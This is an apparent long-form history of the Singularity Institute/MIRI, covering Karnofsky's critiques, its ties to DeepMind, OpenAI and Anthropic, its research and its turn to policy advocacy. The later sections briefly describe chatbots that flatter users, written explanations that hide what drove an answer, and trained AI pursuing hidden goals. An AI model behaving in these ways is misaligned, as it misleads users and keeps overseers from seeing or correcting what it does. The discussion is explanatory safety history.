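Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's work would matter only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump. Otherwise, specialised AI might first change the world, or the study of AI, so much that nobody would need the institute's earlier theory. He also suspected that making a program useful might involve making it friendly, since programmers judged an assistant such as Apple's Siri intelligent when it did what people wanted. He thought it over 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant.

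Muehlhauser replied that the case didn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capability. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks because they were easy to copy and improve. They wouldn't necessarily do what people liked, but research could make good behaviour more likely, and some of that research might take decades. He said the institute wasn't tied to one theory and wanted a team of experts who could work out which problems mattered as AI developed.

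This was a much better case for working on AI safety than the one Karnofsky had criticised, and later events have supported it. Progress has been gradual, the phrase "Friendly AI" has nearly disappeared, and many people now work on the problem it referred to. But the reply made the institute harder to assess. Donors can check whether a group has solved a particular problem, but "experts on whatever turns out to matter" have no obvious deadline or product. Karnofsky answered that the broader the mission, the more impressive the team had to be.

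### Doubts about the organisation

He didn't think the team was impressive enough. Thiel and Ray Kurzweil supported the institute, but their public statements made him suspect that both disagreed with it about AI. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, and their evidence was mainly the Sequences. He had enjoyed these and agreed with most of them, but he compared them to good essays about basketball, which don't prove that the author can play. He worried that people so confident in their own reasoning would blame critics for misunderstanding them instead of improving their arguments.

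He also found that the staff spent most of their time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness, and he was troubled by the 2009 theft, which had cost more than a fifth of that year's budget. He advised donors who cared about extinction to put their money into a fund reserved for the subject and wait for a better charity. He thought the institute should have some funding, but he found the case for its current level weaker.

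Muehlhauser conceded a lot of this. He wrote that the institute hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements, and that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. He defended the years of movement-building by arguing that a research team needed a few million dollars a year and enough suitable mathematicians, and that the institute had had neither.

### Muehlhauser's reforms

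Muehlhauser became executive director within nine months of first contacting the institute and had no management experience. He says in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that, as one of his first projects as an intern, he spent over a hundred hours with the staff writing a strategic plan. It was the institute's first strategic plan, written eleven years after its founding.

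In the discussion under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, he listed other improvements, many of which had begun before he took charge. For example, the institute had merged its bank accounts, and three or four people now checked them regularly. When he called its advisers, most said that nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice.

Yudkowsky wrote there that the institute could not have made these changes without more money than it used to have. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, replying that many of them cost very little and that others cost less than things the institute had already paid for, such as Ben Goertzel's AGI research. Yudkowsky then explained that he had known he couldn't run the organisation himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either. His answer was honest, but it meant that donors had paid for years of poor management that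 a beginner could improve by reading standard guides and asking for help.

One reader commented on Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* that a friend who studied accounting would never give to an organisation without an outside audit. The institute's first audit covered its 2016 accounts.

Muehlhauser was less willing to submit the institute's research to outside judgement. In February 2011, its staff had told Karnofsky that publishing in academic journals was one way they were testing themselves. By the end of that year, Muehlhauser was arguing that journals usually weren't worth the trouble, because publication took four months to two years and polishing a paper for it took dozens of hours. He estimated that thirty to forty papers had yet to be written up. His reasons were sensible for a group in a hurry, but peer review could have given donors some evidence of the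 work's quality.

The institute did increase its research, which was much closer to what it had always said it was for. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that his next job was to describe open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, while the managers organised research workshops. Paul Christiano was developing a result in mathematical logic from the November 2012 workshop.

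### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he now took the risks from advanced AI far more seriously. He explained why at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

In 2012 he had assumed that a subject this important must have experts, and that if they ignored the institute, they probably had a good reason. He guessed the reason was something like the difference between tools and agents. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and learned that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have an argument against it.

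The response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also surprised Karnofsky. When he skimmed the book before publication, he thought it made much the same case as the institute, only more clearly, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and the critics Karnofsky read did not persuade him. None of the researchers he came across used his argument about tools. After the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, he concluded that the hidden objections he had imagined did not exist, that no field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought about the subject more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

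He came to see concern about AI, once "a strange obsession of the community", as a case of "genuine early insight and impact". He also thought MIRI had become better run and more focused. He no longer associated its staff with Pascal's mugging, because he found that they generally expected to show that their key scenarios had a probability of at least 1 per cent, or even 10 per cent.

But Karnofsky kept much of his old outlook. He still refused to bet on strange ideas that he hadn't investigated, and he thought it was too early to say how much effective altruist organisations had achieved. In *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), he said it was right to care about global catastrophes in general, not only those that could end humanity. He also still likes work that gives quick feedback. He is now at Anthropic, and according to Wiblin, who interviewed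 him there, he believes that AI safety was once mostly frustrating theory but now has useful work for people with almost any skill.

Karnofsky's advice in 2012 may still have been right, even though he later changed his mind. The institute spent roughly $3.5 million from 2009 to 2012. If it deserves even a modest share of the credit for getting people to take AI risk seriously, the early donors made a very good bet. But Karnofsky was advising people about further donations, and the institute had recently been unable to say what it would do with more money. Open Philanthropy later funded MIRI, but by then MIRI had a research programme.

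### Tools and agents in 2026

In 2016 Karnofsky partly gave up on tool AI. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that Hibbard had favoured, and thought it might make agents much easier to build than tools. He had also assumed that programmers would be able to see how an AI reached its conclusions, but large neural networks made this look extremely hard.

For several years after that, his original prediction seemed to be coming true. The first widely used chatbots only answered questions. They could do so on nearly every subject without rewriting their own code, although Yudkowsky had thought it unlikely that anyone could build a superhuman oracle without self-improvement. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins better than any person could, and like Google Maps, it had no goals of its own.

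Tallinn was right about what would happen next. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within weeks a programmer had published Auto-GPT, the "master" program from Tallinn's emails. It repeatedly prompted the model for an action and then carried it out. The leading companies now train their models to work this way, and the models write and run software for hours with little supervision. Google's parent company also owns a self-driving taxi service.

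In a comment on Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a system administrator wrote that once a program of his reliably gave him the right answer, he soon let it act on the answer with as little human input as possible, because checking took time. Karnofsky had expected people to wait until they were very confident that this was safe, but in practice they mostly waited only until it was useful.

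Yudkowsky was right that an AI can still be dangerous without an instruction to act. Chatbots that learn from people's ratings tend to flatter users and agree with their mistakes, though nobody programmed them to deceive. A model's written explanation of an answer can also omit what produced it, so a person who reads the plan before approving it may learn less than Karnofsky hoped.

The distinction between tools and agents is still useful, because a model that can only suggest a command does less damage than one that can run it, and many people would prefer the first kind. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told the podcast Clearer Thinking that most people picture AI as a tool, whereas he believed that nobody could control a true superintelligence. But there is little support for Karnofsky's most serious charge, that the institute made AI more dangerous by steering people towards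 agents. Companies built agents because customers would pay to have work done for them, a reason that didn't depend on any theory of Friendliness.

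## Did the institute help to start the AI laboratories?

Both admirers and critics of the institute credit it with helping to start the companies that are now building AGI. The best-known version of the claim comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who tweeted in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (quoted in *Open AI Dangerous Technology*, 2023, a reposted news article). Yudkowsky had spent twenty years arguing that nobody should build AGI without a theory of how to make it safe, so if Altman was right, the institute's main effect was close to the opposite of its aim.

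The case that the institute helped is strongest for DeepMind, because Yudkowsky introduced one of its founders to its first major investor. OpenAI's founders took ideas from people around the institute, and Anthropic's founders had friends and a backer among those people.

### DeepMind

Shane Legg knew the institute before he co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Its Canadian branch had given him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*. On Halloween 2009 he gave a talk with the same title to about fifty people at a meeting of British transhumanists. He finished with a slide about the early 2020s called "the Halloween Scenario", as Wood (2009) recounts in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*.

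But Ray Kurzweil, not the institute, convinced Legg that AGI was coming. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed this belief around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that algorithms able to exploit this growth would become increasingly valuable, so people would find them. He expected that in the 2020s a model could learn from more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. His forecast was a good description of what happened, and it has little in common with the idea of a seed AI that rewrites its own code.

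Legg also disagreed with the institute's strategy. In a 2009 blog post, written a year before he co-founded DeepMind, he said that the institute seemed to trust only a single, centrally coordinated effort towards a provably correct design, and that "betting on one horse" meant almost certain failure. He wanted an organisation that worked like a venture capital firm. It would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team was getting close to AGI, everyone would concentrate on making its design as safe as possible.

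Hassabis was further from the institute. He told Fortune that he came to AI through physics, chess and an interest in how his own mind worked. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography, *The Infinity Machine*, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that AI would be safest in the hands of one group. He imagined an elite team of scientists working in seclusion, like the Manhattan Project. On this point he was closer to Yudkowsky than Legg was.

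In 2010, the year Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, Hassabis went to a party at Peter Thiel's house in San Francisco. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but very different strengths. According to Business Insider, Thiel agreed to see all three founders the next day. Thiel and his venture capital firm then invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million), which was eighteen times what Thiel had given the institute in 2007 and about three times its total donations in 2010.

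Legg names Thiel among DeepMind's backers in *From academia to industry*, so the investment itself is not in doubt. The evidence for Yudkowsky's part in it is less direct. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on interviews with more than eighty people, says that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, but doesn't name its source. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky only with "a role" in the introduction.

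Hassabis would probably have reached Thiel without the introduction. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he told the Times, so he had chosen his investor long before the party. Thiel's willingness to listen mattered more. Few investors in 2010 would have listened seriously to three people who wanted to build a machine that could do anything a brain could do, but Thiel had been supporting the institute for almost five years. The institute may therefore have helped DeepMind most by getting Thiel used to the idea. But he also liked investments that other people avoided, and might have backed such a company anyway.

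By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind because he found it too expensive and too mainstream. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two of his students showed that a neural network could recognise objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. Google then won an auction to hire the three of them for $44 million. If Thiel had turned Hassabis down in 2010, DeepMind might have started two or three years later with someone else's money, or its founders might have gone to work for Google directly.

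Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind after Thiel. His fund took no part in the first round but joined two later ones and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. At Google's offer of $650 million, a stake of that size was worth about $6.5 million.

### OpenAI

DeepMind's founding also led, less directly, to OpenAI's. About two years after the party, Hassabis met Elon Musk at a conference that Thiel's fund organised. Musk later told him he wanted to colonise Mars so that people could escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow them there. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk had not thought of that danger, and he soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology.

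Musk tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, but Google bought it instead. In July 2015 he quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital minds. The next month Musk hosted the first meeting of an ethics board that DeepMind's founders had demanded as a condition of the sale. He and Reid Hoffman, another investor, listened to DeepMind's plans and then helped to start a competitor. According to Mallaby, Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him.

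So if Yudkowsky's introduction mattered to DeepMind, it mattered a little to OpenAI too. But Google's purchase of DeepMind and Musk's falling-out with Page were at least as important, and neither involved the institute.

The institute's influence on Altman is easier to document. In blog posts from early 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then MIRI's executive director. That May he told Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. The email later became public through Musk's lawsuit.

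OpenAI launched that December as a nonprofit. In their announcement, the founders wrote that they wanted to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They reported pledges of $1 billion from donors including Thiel.

These documents are better evidence than Altman's tweet, which he wrote more than seven years after the founding. The tweet also called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI and said that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Altman can speak directly about his own motives, but he was writing about a man who had become one of his harshest critics, and the news article in *Open AI Dangerous Technology* suggests that Altman may have been trolling him. Later writers have sometimes omitted this ambiguity. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, describes Yudkowsky simply as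 someone who Altman "thinks deserves a Nobel Prize".

The tweet is probably partly serious. Altman told an interviewer that "it's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", according to Fortune (2025). Anyone reading about it then would soon have come across Yudkowsky or people he had influenced. But "more than anyone else" is hard to believe. Ilya Sutskever, the researcher whom Altman worked hardest to recruit, was one of the two students in Hinton's auction. He had learned to build neural networks in a university laboratory, and essays about AI risk could not have replaced that knowledge.

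Yudkowsky did not want anyone to start OpenAI. He said on a podcast in 2023 that he cried alone late at night after its creation. Altman accepted Yudkowsky's claims that AGI was possible, important and dangerous, but rejected the conclusion that people should wait for a theory. The institute had no way to make readers accept the whole argument. Before 2003, Yudkowsky had believed that delaying AI was dangerous and that the right people should hurry to build it.

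### From charity to company

In 2004 the institute was trying to raise $20,000 for one researcher. The sums that the laboratories needed soon made donations look very small:

| Year | Who received the money | Amount | Multiple of $20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | The institute, as the most it hoped its drive would raise | $20,000 | 1 |
| 2010 | DeepMind, from Thiel and his firm | $2.25 million | about 110 |
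| From 2015 | OpenAI, from all its donors | about $130 million | 6,500 |
| 2019 | OpenAI, from Microsoft | $1 billion | 50,000 |
| 2023 | Anthropic, from Amazon and Google | $6 billion | 300,000 |

The third figure is OpenAI's own total for gifts to the nonprofit, which is about an eighth of the amount pledged. Musk said he had given around $100 million, but Fortune (2023) reported doubts about this, and OpenAI later said he had given less than $45 million.

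Yudkowsky guessed in 2000 that $100 million to $1 billion would definitely be enough to reach the singularity. OpenAI later received $100 million from donors and, in 2019, $1 billion from Microsoft, and it still needed far more. The institute's income in 2012, its best year to that point, was $1.6 million, or 0.16% of Microsoft's investment.

Altman attributes the change to cost. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, he recalls that after the language model GPT-3, OpenAI "needed a lot more money to keep scaling" and was moving towards billion-dollar models. He seems to have confused the dates, because GPT-3 came out in 2020 and the Microsoft deal closed in 2019. The founders had already seen the problem by late 2017, when Musk wanted to take control of OpenAI and turn it into a commercial operation allied with his car company, Tesla. The others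 refused, he left in February 2018, and OpenAI had to find another source of money. It set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit, and Microsoft invested in that company.

This arrangement was supposed to leave the charity in charge. In November 2023 its board tried to use that power by dismissing Altman, because some members no longer trusted him to build AI that would benefit humanity. Investors pressed the board, employees threatened to follow Altman out, and it gave in within five days. Yudkowsky had once worried that donors on a board would lose their nerve and interfere, and had proposed letting the engineers leave with the code. At OpenAI, the engineers used their freedom to leave against the board that was meant to protect the mission.

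In 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control and received a stake then worth $130 billion, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026). By May 2026 the whole company was worth $852 billion.

Musk had sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had illegally converted a charity into a business. He wanted as much as $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring. On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that he had waited too long to sue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its advisory verdict and dismissed the case, without settling whether OpenAI had broken its promise to donors. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*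 explains that he had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment. Musk announced an appeal, and SFist reported that an antitrust question was still open.

Being a charity therefore protected OpenAI's founders much less than Yudkowsky had hoped when he argued against taking investors' money. They could begin without promising a profit, but they couldn't raise enough in donations to pay for the computers. The OpenAI Foundation's stake, however, was worth about a thousand times all the gifts the nonprofit had received. If the foundation spends that money well, the gifts will have done far more good than they could have done alone, though through a kind of company that many donors had wanted to avoid.

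### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's work on large language models, disliked the Microsoft deal because he thought it was making OpenAI too commercial. Metz and colleagues, citing five people familiar with the matter, report that he and others asked the board to push Altman out. When this failed, they left, and in 2021 a group of about fifteen founded Anthropic, which planned to build AI under much tighter controls.

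The Times describes Amodei as having "ties to the effective altruist community", and other evidence supports this. Legg told Patel that he had known Amodei since about 2005 and had talked with him on and off about AGI safety. Amodei also joined Karnofsky's call with Tallinn in 2011. When Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Amodei was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021.

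These ties are close, but most are with Karnofsky, who was still advising donors not to support the institute in 2012. Amodei, who had disagreed with Tallinn on the 2011 call, took the danger seriously without accepting the institute's plan, much as Legg had. Tallinn is the clearest link to the institute itself, but he invested after the founders had decided to leave OpenAI.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The founders set up the trust to hold Anthropic to its stated mission of developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

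### Did the warnings speed up AGI?

People who feared AGI could speed it up by competing to build it safely. Suleyman told the Times that he saw no contradiction in warning about AI and developing it, because the goal was to reduce the harms and keep the benefits. Each new laboratory could say the same while giving the others a reason to hurry. According to *Book review*, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT in 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Mallaby concludes that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once the public had embraced ChatGPT, and five months later Hassabis told him that it was "wartime".

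Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The reviewer isn't convinced, and points out that Musk and Altman started it for reasons that seem unrelated to competition from China, the excuse people often give. That is a fair objection to blaming China, but it doesn't show that there would have been no race without them. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu were already bidding for AI researchers in 2012 and 2013.

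Legg accepts part of the charge. He told Patel that DeepMind had "accelerated capabilities", and that AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, had changed some people's minds about AI. But he thought much of the progress would have come soon anyway, because researchers about to publish an idea often find that someone else has just had it. His main example was ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that Hinton's team used. It drew a lot of investment into AI, and DeepMind had no part in it. Legg has an obvious interest in believing this, but his example is a good one.

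He also thought DeepMind had made safety research more respectable. His first safety researcher, in about 2013, would work on the subject only part-time, because the researcher's career could have suffered if he had dropped his other work. By hiring safety researchers and publishing their papers, an AGI company could give the subject some of the credibility that the institute had sought for it since 2000.

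A reasonable guess is that the institute's circle brought the first dedicated AGI companies forward by a few years and the technology itself by less. Cheaper computers, more data and better training methods would have attracted large companies to the field in any case. The circle probably had more influence on who led the laboratories and how they talked about the danger.

### The TESCREAL critique

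Some critics think these shared beliefs explain the AI companies better than any introduction at a party. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres name seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope to spread minds through space, and longtermists think that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do. Gebru and Torres trace the group to early twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the promise of utopia and the fear of extinction both direct money towards AGI and away from people whom AI already harms.

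This is largely accurate as a history of the institute. Its founders met on the Extropians' mailing list, ran a list for Singularitarians and later recruited through the Rationalist community that Yudkowsky started. The language has also spread. Hassabis, who was never part of these groups, has said that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

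It works less well as an explanation of the AI industry. Hinton expected governments to use AI to terrorise people, but when Bostrom asked why he did his research anyway, he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Microsoft and Amazon invested because they expected customers. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, objected in 2023 that the acronym made a loose set of movements look like a conspiracy and overlooked their left-wing members. The writer Ozy Brennan complained in 2024 that it lumps together people who disagree. Ben Goertzel and Yudkowsky belonged to several of the same movements but reached opposite conclusions about whether to build AGI.

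Transhumanism has a real link to eugenics, but it is weak evidence about the present. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Yudkowsky's main proposal for what an AI should do, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, however, takes everyone's wishes into account, whatever their abilities. Critics would do better to ask whether such a procedure could work.

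Gebru and Torres's best argument is that engineers cannot fully test AGI for safety. Engineers can test a system with a defined purpose by checking whether it does that job safely, but AGI is supposed to do everything, so no set of tests can cover its uses. Gebru and Torres want developers to build narrower systems instead. The companies would reply that they do test general models, and that partial tests are better than none. But Yudkowsky also thinks such tests are inadequate, so on this question he and his critics are closer to each other than to the companies.

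Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned journalist, attacks the predictions themselves in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He begins with Yudkowsky's hopes for "perfect health, immortality" and treats superintelligent AI and space empires as fantasies that flatter rich men. AI has improved so much since then that the prospect of superhuman machines is now hard to dismiss. Immortality and space empires are no closer, and people can believe in powerful AI without expecting either.

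Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, focus more on how the community decides what to believe. They argue that its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. A newcomer may learn about AI risk on a forum, take career advice from the same circle, and then do research that its funders pay for and its members judge. The institute had the same problem on a smaller scale when it recruited people who had learned to reason from Yudkowsky's essays. Closed circles can still be right, and AI researchers outside this one, such as Stuart Russell, came to share the concern. But the critics give a good reason to give more weight to agreement from people like Russell than to agreement from people the community trained.

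## What became of the theory-first approach after 2013?

From 2013 MIRI had a few mathematicians, no conferences to run and enough money for research, so it could try to produce the theory that its 2004 policy required. It spent about $25 million over the next eight years. At the end of 2020 its leaders admitted that their main line of research had largely failed, and since 2023 MIRI has concentrated on persuading governments to stop the development of superhuman AI.

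### The mathematics of a trustworthy reasoner

MIRI published its first research agenda, on what it called "agent foundations", in 2014. According to the summary in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, MIRI's researchers looked for gaps in the theory of how an ideal reasoner would think and choose, rather than trying to design an AI, because they expected this work to make a safe design easier later.

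A real AI would be part of the world it reasoned about, much smaller than that world, and able to change itself. Textbooks usually describe a program that is separate from its problem, as a chess program is separate from the board, so their theory had many gaps.

Suppose such an AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. Before approving the successor, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent mathematical system cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. The AI could approve a successor with a weaker system of proof, but after enough generations its successors could prove very little. So even keeping a goal stable, which Yudkowsky had thought fairly straightforward in 2004, turned out to be difficult.

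Nate Soares, who became executive director in 2015, called the purpose of this work "deconfusion". His example in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student can now learn to handle correctly. He hoped to give AGI developers equally clear ideas about goals and optimization.

### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result deals with uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so the chance that a distant digit of pi is a 7 must be either 0 or 100 per cent, because the definition of pi determines the digit. A person who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly say 10 per cent. An AI would need to guess a program's output in the same way whenever it had no time to run the program, including when the program was its own successor.

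In *Logical Induction* (2016), MIRI's Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues found a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements by treating the probabilities as prices. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a reasoner that gives a statement a 50 per cent chance has to buy or sell that statement's share at 50 cents. The reasoner meets the standard set in *Logical Induction* if no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits from it over time while risking only a limited sum.

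Suppose a reasoner prices the claim "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents for every digit in an endless series of distant digits. A trader can sell one share of each claim, collecting 50 cents every time and paying out $1 about one time in ten, so it makes an average of 40 cents a share for ever. To pass the test, the reasoner has to lower its prices towards 10 cents, where the trader makes nothing. If the reasoner prices a statement and its opposite at 60 cents each, a trader can sell both for $1.20 and will have to pay out only $1, so the two probabilities have to end up adding to 100 per cent.

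To pass the same test, the reasoner has to notice patterns. If a program always prints an even number, some trader will eventually bet on that every time, so the reasoner has to raise its price for the bet towards $1, even for runs of the program it has no time to carry out. It also comes to have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, without the paradoxes that self-reference usually causes.

Garrabrant and his colleagues also gave an algorithm that passes this test. It simulates more and more traders, limits what each can lose, and every day searches for prices at which their combined trades earn almost nothing. The algorithm is much too slow for practical use, and its guarantee covers only the long run. A trader that exploits the reasoner's errors for a million days and then stops has made only a limited profit, so a reasoner can be badly wrong for a million days and still pass.

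Even a fast version of logical induction would not make an AI safe, because it deals only with what to believe. It gives no way to set a neural network's goals or to find out what they are. Soares agreed that machine-learning researchers had no use for it and said it wasn't meant to be useful to them. He was excited because a few years earlier nobody could write down a sensible theory of probabilities for logical statements, even in principle.

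### Open Philanthropy's doubts

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Karnofsky worked, tried to find out how good this mathematics was by reviewing five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous eighteen months. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and it also commissioned reviews from eight academics. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

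The advisers judged that the five results together were about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within twenty years. Christiano, who had thought about these problems the longest, was generally the most optimistic.

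MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they had too little time to discuss its ideas. The prediction may have been right, but it left donors without a test that could show MIRI had failed to make progress.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on the alignment problem, and it wasn't sure its own assessment was right. It also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem.

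A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more, $3.75 million over three years. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, this was largely because a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction. Most of its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a much better case that the research had at least a modest chance of being extremely valuable.

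Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. MIRI (2020) called the 2020 grant its largest to date. Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, supplied $1.46 million of it. Open Philanthropy wrote that its view of the basic arguments for and against MIRI had changed little, and that a committee had set the amount. The four grants totaled $14.6 million, so the funder's doubts had a large effect on the first grant and much less on the last.

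### Research behind closed doors

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI partly because some of MIRI's staff were turning to machine learning. But the programme MIRI began in 2017 went in nearly the opposite direction. MIRI looked for a replacement for gradient descent, the method that trains a neural network through many small adjustments that reduce its errors. It wanted a method that was as broadly useful as gradient descent but that people could understand from the start.

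The new work involved writing software to test ideas, mostly in the programming language Haskell, so MIRI hired engineers. One of them, the Haskell developer Edward Kmett, earned $428,513 in 2019, nearly three times Yudkowsky's pay.

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. He worried that a better understanding of AI might help people build it faster, and gave two examples to show why this was hard to predict. Interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that tracks its own rounding errors, makes computers more reliable but no faster, so publishing a discovery like that would be harmless. Probability theory seemed just as abstract, but it was central to the invention of modern neural networks.

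MIRI's researchers had also noticed that they avoided whole lines of thought in case the results were dangerous, and that they thought more freely when they had agreed in advance not to share anything. Soares expected the nondisclosure policy to make it substantially harder for MIRI to recruit people, raise money and get criticism from outsiders. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios for *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the policy was useful, if only because others would learn what happened to an organisation that tried it.

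Soares had written in 2018 that nobody on MIRI's project expected the research to "die soon". Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, he reported that it had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders couldn't help him work out which, because he had not shown them the research.

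### From research to warning

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan and did not find one in research. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in 2023, explained in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI's main objective since that year had been an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Public communication would support that aim, and research would rank below both.

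GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of MIRI's staff expected, and the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than expected. Bourgon attended a forum in the US Senate where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but less unlikely than anything else he knew of. If governments would not agree to stop, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop later.

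One colleague objected in a note to the same post, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at politics and should do technical work, preferably experimental, that could convince government advisers and the people running the AI companies. MIRI's status as a public charity also limited how much it could promote particular policies.

Bourgon reported that Soares and Yudkowsky now thought humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human minds first, perhaps by uploading them, and leave the problem to those smarter humans. In 1999 Yudkowsky had rejected uploading because it would come too late. The new plan depends on stopping AI for long enough to develop uploading or another form of enhancement first.

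### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In their September 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

Their argument starts from the claim that modern AI is "grown, not crafted". Engineers write the training process, but it produces a vast set of numbers that nobody can interpret, so they neither choose nor see what the system ends up wanting. Soares had made a similar argument about evolution in 2018. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people came to want ice cream and birth control. Training that rewards good behaviour might likewise produce an AI that wants something else, and nobody would find out until it was powerful enough to get it.

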